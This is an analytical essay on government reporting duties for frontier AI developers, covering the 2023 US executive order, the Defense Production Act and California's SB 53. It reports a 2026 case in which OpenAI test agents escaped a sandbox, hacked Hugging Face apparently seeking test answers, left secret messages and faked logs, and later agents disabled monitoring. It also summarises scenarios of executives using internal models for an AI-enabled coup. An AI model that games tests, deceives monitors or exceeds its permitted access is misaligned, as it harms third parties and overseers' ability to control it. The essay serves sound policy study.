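# Government notification duties as a check on AI developers, and how they fail when governments benefit

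## How a report to government is supposed to restrain an AI developer

A notification duty requires an AI developer to tell a named public body or official, the recipient, about a capability of one of its models, an incident, a training run, or a use of a model inside the company. Most such duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several laws identify these companies by how much computation they use for training. The developer does not need the recipient's consent and can carry on after reporting, unless the recipient uses some other power to stop it.

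Reporting duties have different triggers. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes these thresholds and proposes that developers also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to write malware or help turn a pathogen into a weapon. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers to report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also covers internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without any public release. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks they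 see in that use, normally every three months.

Notification is easily confused with public disclosure, audits and licensing. Public disclosure lets anyone react to the information, whereas only the recipient can react to a confidential report. Under SB 53, developers publish their safety frameworks and send their internal-use summaries privately. In an audit, an outsider examines the systems instead of reading the company's account of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that David Rein of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found new vulnerabilities. Licensing requires the developer to wait for an authority's approval, which notification does not.

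### The case for telling a government

Kolt and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, based their 2024 proposal on the fact that developers know what their models can do and governments mostly do not. If a company reports that a model has acquired a new biological or cyber capability, national security officials can ask for further tests or prepare defences that no company could organise alone. Other developers can learn from a reported failure before they repeat it. A company that must hand over its safety results also has less to gain by rushing ahead without addressing them. Aviation, medicine and finance had long used this kind of reporting, in some cases extending it to near misses, events that did no harm but foreseeably could have.

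Reporting to government is attractive partly because a government can, in principle, keep sensitive information confidential, including training methods that a company will not publish and pathogen recipes that nobody should publish. Kolt and colleagues therefore proposed that details of development and deployment go only to government. Findings about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own.

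Some evidence suggests that better-informed officials make models safer. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their safety classifiers. The testers found flaws including "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. But the testers had direct access to the systems, which is much more than a report provides, and the companies had granted that access voluntarily.

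A report to government is meant to restrain an AI developer in two ways. The recipient may respond by asking questions, ordering tests or imposing limits. The developer's leaders may also decide differently because they know they will have to describe their decision to an official. The second effect takes less government effort and is probably more common, but it lasts only as long as the leaders believe the official might act.

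### Models that nobody outside can see

Officials can learn about a model on sale from user complaints, researchers' tests, journalism and competitors' probing, as well as from the developer. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and information gets out only when the company releases it. The internal model may also be more dangerous than the one on sale. Companies do their own research with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they can let an internal model read proprietary code or start training runs.

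Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives an idea of how long the gap can last. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company held a 24-hour safety review, its first of that kind, and then opened an early version to internal users on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put the period of unannounced use at "at least six weeks". Anthropic's summary of the outside testing mentions government organisations but not when they began, so we can't tell from it how early any official knew. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for longer, about six months, before releasing it. Six weeks is short enough that a model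 could go from first use to public announcement between two quarterly summaries.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gave the fullest early account of what a company's leaders could do with such a lead. It was published by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper notes that access to an internal model may narrow to the company's leadership, or in the extreme to the chief executive alone. It describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next model. They might use it to write persuasive material, find particular people's psychological weak points and plan complicated schemes. They might begin with harmless purposes and drift into harmful ones. Corporate abuse ordinarily requires subordinates, who can refuse or talk, and it leaves a paper trail, but an executive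 who uses AI for staff work needs far fewer people to cooperate. The most extreme outcome in the scenario is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately, relying on AI in place of human supporters.

Stix and colleagues also calculated how quickly a hidden lead might grow. Suppose algorithms normally improve enough each year that a developer needs only a third of the computation to reach the same performance. Efficiency after t years is then 3^t times its starting value. If an internal model triples that yearly rate, efficiency grows as 9^t, and since 9^0.5 = 3, the company makes a year's progress in six months. This faster progress doesn't require new data centres, whose construction outsiders would notice. The tripling is an assumption, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was little public evidence about internal use. The resulting pace, two years of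 progress in one, is also the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview did not cross that threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, on what a useful report on internal use would contain. It covers the danger of a model misbehaving on its own initiative and the danger of an insider misusing, stealing or tampering with one. In each case, the company would report on means, motive and opportunity. For the model, these are what it can do (including how much of the company's real research it performs), how it behaves when it appears to be unwatched, and what permissions and monitoring it works under. For insiders, they are how much the model adds to what a person could do with public tools,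 how the company vets staff, and how many people have access at each level.

The guide is stricter than the law on timing. It keeps quarterly reports as a backstop but would also require a developer to report within 14 days whenever a new internal system undermined its previous argument for safety. If the 14 days were counted from the first internal use of Mythos Preview, the report would have been due by about 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

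Delaney and colleagues want the material on insiders to go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a description of vetting and monitoring would help a malicious employee evade them. The precaution is reasonable, but it means the regulator may be the only outsider who ever reads the records of who used a model and how much. Those records might expose a chief executive's private use of the model.

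### Five conditions

A report can restrain a developer only if the developer makes it and it is true and complete. The recipient must also understand it, have the legal power to act on it, and want to act. A hypothetical case shows how each of these conditions can fail. A company has a model that can break into almost any mobile phone, and the chief executive and four researchers know this. The law requires the company to tell a state agency about dangerous capabilities in models that the company uses extensively in-house.

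The executive may decide that five people running trials counts as research, not extensive use, and not report it. He could make this argument under real statutes, since Kwon and Casper found that California's and New York's laws both refer to extensive internal use without defining it. The agency would struggle to catch him unless one of the four researchers talked, because officials would not know to ask for the records of a system they did not know existed.

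Or he files a true but vague report, describing "substantial gains in software analysis". Both state laws ask for summaries of the company's risk assessments, without the underlying data, and neither gives officials an independent way to check them. Kolt and colleagues raised a more innocent route to the same result as a difficulty for their own scheme. A company that must disclose its test results may choose not to test very thoroughly, which leaves its report honest but nearly empty.

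Suppose instead that the report describes the phone attack in full, but the agency has two lawyers and nobody who can judge whether the result is alarming or routine, so they file it away. Delaney and colleagues try to reduce this risk by asking companies to include the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions and to attach full methods in a technical annex. These additions help a reader with some training but do little for an agency that has no such reader.

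Even if an engineer at the agency saw the danger at once, she could not close off access to the model if the law only let her receive reports and seek fines for late ones. SB 53 has a similar gap. It requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk of internal use and to follow its own plan, but sets no minimum standard for that plan. A federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further and bar the deployment of systems that do not comply. However, it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover the phone-breaking model, which is used only internally.

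Finally, suppose the agency has every power it could want but answers to a minister who faces an election and would like to read his rivals' messages. He thanks the company, classifies the report and asks for access to the tool. The duty has then made things worse, because the minister would not have known about the tool without the report, and the executive now has a protector in government.

A report restrains a developer only if all five conditions hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These figures are illustrative, and independence is too optimistic an assumption. An executive who expects the agency to do nothing has less reason to be candid with it, and a minister who wants the tool can let the company know he would prefer the next report to be vague.

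### When the recipient is the problem

Kolt and colleagues recognized that the value of reporting depended heavily on who received the reports. They listed four qualities a government body would need: security against leaks, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence, meaning the motivation to respond impartially. They proposed remedies for shortcomings in most of these areas. Governments could pay for staff and expertise. To improve the reports themselves, lawmakers could offer safe harbors, which spare a company some of the legal consequences of what it reports, and could punish misreporting, which approved auditors would help detect.

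The paper gave much less attention to independence, and only half a sentence to the possibility that recipients might misuse what they learn. The American recipients it named as suitable included the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both of which work for the President. Two features would make a report harder to suppress, since outside experts would also receive the findings about risk and different agencies could receive different parts. But the proposal rested on the assumption that the government wanted to restrain dangerous uses and mainly lacked the information to do it.

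The officials who receive a report can cause a notification duty to fail in three ways, and the cases from 2023 to 2026 test all three. The simplest is incapacity, where officials cannot understand the report or have no legal power to act on it. Funding and legislation can in principle fix this.

Collusion is an understanding between developer and recipient that a report will be withheld, softened or ignored to the benefit of both. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why even a power-hungry company might want to tell the President about its secret project. If he knows nothing and an employee exposes the project, he may shut it down. If the company's leaders have already brought him in, saying they need help to keep the technology from China, he becomes a "fellow conspirator" and sees the employee as a traitor. The essay also cites a precedent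 for telling only part of a government. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funds. The essay's account of the President is a prediction about motives, not evidence that any company has struck such a bargain, but it does show that a company can keep the executive branch fully informed and still escape restraint. The essay recommends that companies also report to the public by publishing capability scores and a safety argument open to comment, although this would tell some bad actors some things sooner.

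The remaining failure occurs when the government itself wants to use the technology, and it requires no bargain with the developer. The developer may report honestly, and officials may fully understand the report and respond at once by demanding access for surveillance or for use against domestic opponents, even if the developer objects. Giving the recipient more staff and wider powers is the natural remedy when it lacks the capacity to handle reports, but would make this failure more dangerous.

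## The 2023 US order that made developers report large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies that train the largest AI models to report to the Commerce Department. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks. These included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model with safeguards against such uses still met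 the definition. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the order based the reporting duty on its computation thresholds (10^26 operations for most models) until Commerce chose other criteria.

Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from tampering. They had to report who owned and held each model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run the model, and how they protected those weights. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Until the government's standards institute issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. The wording did not clearly require companies to run tests they had not chosen to run. This left room for developers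 to test less so that they would have less to report, a problem that Kolt and colleagues raised.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days, so its owner could train a reportable model within weeks.

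Because the duty began with training, Commerce could learn of a model that the company never released. But none of the listed items covered how the company's own staff used a finished model, so the company could have complied in full without mentioning that an executive had private access to one.

### The quarterly schedule

Commerce gathered its first reports through a survey in January 2024. In September, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting requirement in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024).

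Any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months, would have to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October. The email would only have to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions about training, weights, red-team results and other safety or national security matters. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

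The six-month look-ahead could have given officials early warning of runs planned well in advance. But a company that decided on 16 April to start training in May would not have had to mention it until 15 July, and its detailed answers would not have been due before mid-August.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It noted that 10^26 operations was more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed, so the reports would mostly have covered future models. BIS put the total work for companies at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. It did not say in the notice who at the bureau would judge test results about pathogens or self-replication. Neither the reporting section of the order nor the proposed rule let officials delay a training run or restrict a model. If a company's answer alarmed them, they could ask more questions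 or look for authority to act under another law.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

An executive order can bind private companies only if a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. Biden cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 as his authority for the reporting duty. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, three parts of the Act are in force. Title I lets the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first, Title III lets it pay companies to expand production, and Title VII lets it assess the country's industrial base, among other things. Lawfare reports that Biden used the Title VII power to collect information, not the Title I power to compel companies, which later came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

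The power to demand information comes from section 705 of the Act, which the U.S. Code titles *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The President may require reports from anyone, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as he thinks it "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power covers studies of whether an industry can support the national defence. The President must first have someone with authority define the purpose of the inquiry, and must make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. If a company defies a subpoena, a court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt. Anyone who wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to deter a frontier developer, though the prison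 term might deter its chief executive.

BIS began its argument from this text with the Act's purpose, which is to keep American industry able to supply the national defence, a term that includes homeland security and critical infrastructure. It said that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were already building AI into their products, and that foundation models would improve them. The government therefore needed to know who was developing such models, whether they were reliable and secure enough to use, and whether an enemy could turn them into weapons. BIS concluded that gathering this information was an industry study of the kind that section 705 permits. Presidents had already delegated the power to conduct such studies to Commerce, which had delegated it to BIS.

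This reasoning gave the reports a purpose besides safety. BIS wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that American companies' models "are available to the defense industrial base". It also wanted the information to decide whether to "stimulate development" of particular kinds of model. A company would therefore have reported a dangerous capability, under the same law, to a government that might want more of it.

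### The argument over the President's authority

Neil Chilson argued against this use of the Act in his March 2024 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. Chilson was head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He argued that the Act is meant to increase production, and that governments had mostly used section 705 to find out where an industry fell short so that they could spend Title III money on expanding it. In his view, the new duty would not increase production, had no end date, and applied to companies that might have no government contract. He also argued that only Congress could create such a regime, and that it was already considering dozens of AI bills. He considered the Act an emergency power and saw no emergency, since the United States already led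 the world in AI.

Other Republicans and free-market groups agreed. Senator Mike Rounds told reporters there was no national emergency on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). In Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023), Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called the President inconsistent for not using the same Act to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary to object.

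The emergency argument is the weakest of these, because nothing in section 705 makes the information power depend on an emergency. The order also had some precedent, since BIS already surveyed industries under section 705 for the Defense Department, NASA and others. But at the hearing where Chilson testified, *White House Overreach on AI* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024), a congressman asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he knew of no case. Chilson's complaint about purpose has more force. A survey of who can build large models fits the idea of an industry study well, but a permanent duty to hand over the results of tests for self-replication looks much more like safety regulation.

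At the hearing, the order's defenders mostly argued that it was needed. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that this Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and that a President had to act when Congress would not. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said that Biden had turned to the Act because Congress had not legislated. Congress's inaction explains the President's decision but does not widen his authority under section 705, so the legal defence rests on the BIS argument about industry studies. No court appears to have ruled on that argument before the order ended.

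The critics also worried about what the government would do with the reports. Thierer warned that officials had used information from companies to intimidate and coerce people without due process. Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, pointed out that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before. She also cited a Brookings scholar's warning that a list of computing clusters would give foreign enemies a list of targets. Turner Lee replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with accountability. Thierer gave no example involving AI reports, but neither the order nor the proposed rule did much to address the risk that the government might misuse what it learned.

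### What Commerce received

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. BIS confirmed in the proposed rule that it had collected information this way, but it did not disclose how many companies answered, which ones, what they reported, or whether any official acted on the answers. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report. Eight weeks after the survey went out, Chilson could tell Congress only that he had "heard" of a request under the order.

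The government had promised the companies this secrecy. Under section 705, officials may not disclose information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the President decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. BIS promised to treat everything it received under the new rule as confidential. An official who wilfully broke the secrecy provision would face the same maximum penalty as a company that refused to report, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

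Section 705 makes no exception for Congress. It once let congressional committees see certain records from the price controls of the early 1950s, but Congress deleted that paragraph in 1992. A committee might still have obtained the AI reports by subpoena, but it would have had to know what to ask for, because the order's reporting section did not require Commerce to send Congress even a summary.

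There were good reasons for the secrecy, since the reports could have helped a thief find a model's weights or shown a terrorist which tests it had passed. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from learning whether the duty to report changed any company's behaviour. The survey shows that the government could make developers report, but provides no public evidence that reporting restrained them.

### Revocation

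President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had not finalized its proposed rule in the 101 days since public comments closed on 11 October 2024. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, an index of the rule's official documents, lists the proposal but no later documents. If the rule had taken effect by the end of 2024, the first quarterly emails would have been due on 15 January, five days before the revocation.

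A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and take comments on it. But an unwilling administration could have made the rule ineffective without repealing it. The detailed reports depended on BIS sending out questions, and the new officials could have asked very little. The order had also told Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date, so officials could have raised them until hardly any company had to report. A statutory duty would be more secure still, though officials can neglect that too.

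Trump's revocation ended the companies' standing duty to report but left the President's power to demand information in place. Congress later extended the Defense Production Act through September 2026, and section 705 is written to last two years longer than the Act. A President could therefore put the same questions to every developer, or only to the ones he chose, and keep the answers secret. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI relied on voluntary cooperation instead.

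The duty had never been a check on the President. Suppose that in 2024 a developer had reported a model that could break into phones, and the White House had wanted to use it against political opponents. The report would have gone to the Commerce Department, whose head the President can dismiss. Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but only about the thresholds, and all four also answer to the President. The company would have met its obligation by reporting, and only the President could have made the report public. A Commerce official who gave it to a newspaper would have risked a year in prison. This scenario is inferred from the rules, and no such misuse is known.

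## California's incident law and the breach of Hugging Face

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after the federal reporting duty ended. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

### Who must report, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

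Most of these duties depend on the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than $1 billion in property damage, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
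- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
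- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and a note of whether it involved internal use. An urgent report, due within 24 hours, may go to the police instead. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

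The quarterly summaries cover whatever assessments the developer has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer may choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation, for a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue that qualifies a developer as large. Only large developers face this penalty, so a smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it. Large developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks or for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith.

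### Why the breach fell below the threshold

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (2026). The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

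At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Mission Local, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

On most of the definitions, he was clearly right. Tampering with model weights and losing control of a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the published accounts mention no casualties. If nobody was hurt, harm from a catastrophic risk would naturally mean $1 billion in damage, and the accounts mention nothing close to that. Since the loss must come from a single incident, agents could break into one company after another without triggering these definitions, as long as each break-in caused less than $1 billion in damage.

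The breach comes closer to qualifying as deception of the developer, the only kind of incident that requires no victim. The law excludes such deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED and Mission Local both described the exclusion more broadly and explained the gap by saying the law leaves out events during safety evaluations. METR later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. If they did this to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the exclusion does not clearly apply.

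The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not explain further. OpenAI could argue that the agents were cheating on a test and came nowhere near killing 50 people. But the agents had evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, two of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists, and agents able to attack Hugging Face this way might also attack a hospital.

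Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August. In September, Cal OES told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it doesn't address whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The developer also decides whether an incident qualifies before any official does. If it files a report, it must explain why the incident qualifies, but if it decides the incident doesn't qualify, it has no duty to record its reasons or tell anyone.

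In any case, if OpenAI discovered its role just before the announcement on 21 July, it would have had until about 5 August to tell Cal OES, two weeks after it told the public. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, well before the attack. If the law had covered near misses, the state might have learned of that activity in time to ask what the company was doing about it.

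The high threshold was deliberate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no company met the thresholds when the law passed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said the breach would have been reportable under his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

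### How the facts came out

OpenAI notified the European Union, and a spokesperson said it had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But most of what the public knows comes from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own publications, and an investigation that OpenAI allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research to carry out. OpenAI limited that investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

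*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found the same pattern in other recent cases. The public had learned of them from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, so GovAI concluded that the rules had important gaps. Its recommendations included extending them to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

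California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has since sought more information through subpoenas, which SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to issue. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he alleges in his complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, and nobody has confirmed that they describe 80 separate attacks.

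Bonta considers even this incomplete and accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. He said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found. No court has ruled on these claims.

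According to news reports, the suit makes two claims, public nuisance and unfair competition. Both come from general laws that do not require 50 casualties. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation. A court order could restrain the company far more than an SB 53 penalty, but Bonta sued four months after the breach and could do so only because he knew about it.

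*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore leaves companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. Carnegie calls the law "a critical first step" but says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

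SB 53 did a poor job of gathering evidence in July, because it did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of its first year. The law is also weak on verification, because Cal OES cannot inspect a developer's records or test its models.

If the threshold were lowered so that every loss of control during testing was reportable, OpenAI alone would have sent in more than 80 reports, and someone would have had to work out which ones mattered. Carnegie says that how to sort incident information is one of the choices California must make early on.

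OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The passage Engadget quotes does not mention reporting such conduct to the state.

A panel that Newsom convened went further in November, recommending wider incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and a power for state officials to order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". These are still proposals, and legislators do not return until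 7 December. The recommendations that CalMatters lists do not include opening incident reports to the public.

### The office that receives the reports

Cal OES coordinates California's response to emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes. It handles AI reports through its cybersecurity center, part of the homeland security division that Snow runs. Developers and members of the public file reports through the same online portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal and also invites local governments to join a network for sharing information about cyber threats. People who do that work should understand a report about hacking, but it is less clear that they could judge whether a model's deception in testing shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

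Neither SB 53 nor the portal page specifies how many people read the reports or what qualifications they have. Cal OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who earlier worked on the Carnegie report at the University of Oxford. Two other contributors to the report now work for companies the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. The state has to compete with these companies for the few people who understand both the technology and the law. An official who hopes to work for a developer may also be reluctant to challenge it.

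More staff would help Cal OES understand a report but would not let it do much in response. It must review incident reports from developers, may review those from the public, and may pass them to certain other officials. It cannot order a developer to change anything. In August, seven months after the law took effect, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

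### What stays secret, and why

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public-records law, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but need not. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies sent to legislators and the Governor might be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets.

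The law protects the internal-use summaries more strictly. Cal OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the provision on passing reports to other officials does not mention the summaries. The summaries may therefore have the fewest readers, even though they are the documents most likely to reveal what a company is doing with an unreleased model.

Developers may also redact their published safety frameworks and model reports to protect the same interests or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not give Cal OES a right to see that version.

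Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. The annual summary will contain only anonymized and aggregated information and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. It does not include the internal-use summaries.

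The Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that releasing these documents might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. For example, the agents that breached Hugging Face had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and a published account of it could have helped human hackers until someone fixed it. Internal-use summaries could similarly help a malicious insider. Companies may also be more candid, and less inclined to argue that an incident falls outside the law, if they expect their reports to stay confidential.

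These are good reasons to withhold technical details, at least for a time. They are weaker reasons to keep a report secret after the company has fixed the flaw, yet the exemption has no end date. An attacker would also struggle to exploit knowing only that a named company had filed a report on a certain day, but the law does not require the state to publish even that.

### What an outsider could notice

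The law requires Cal OES to review reports but not to reply, investigate or act. If a developer reported that an internal model had been hiding its activity from the company's monitors, an official who wanted to avoid trouble could read the report and file it away without breaking any rule. The official and the company would not need an explicit agreement to ignore the problem.

The public would see nothing until the annual summary, which might include the incident in a total. A total of zero could mean nothing had happened, companies had not reported, or Cal OES had not reviewed what they sent. If the summary never appeared, its absence from the state's register would be a clue. Legislators could ask questions at a hearing, but officials could say the details were confidential.

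The secrecy matters most when a model deceives its developer, because that may leave no victim outside the company and outsiders are least likely to discover it themselves. They would probably hear about deaths or a billion-dollar loss whatever the state did, because there would be victims.

There may already be a real example. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that Bonta's lawsuit mentions OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Their behavior could be a critical safety incident if the agents used deception and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither OpenAI nor Cal OES has to tell the public whether the company filed a report.

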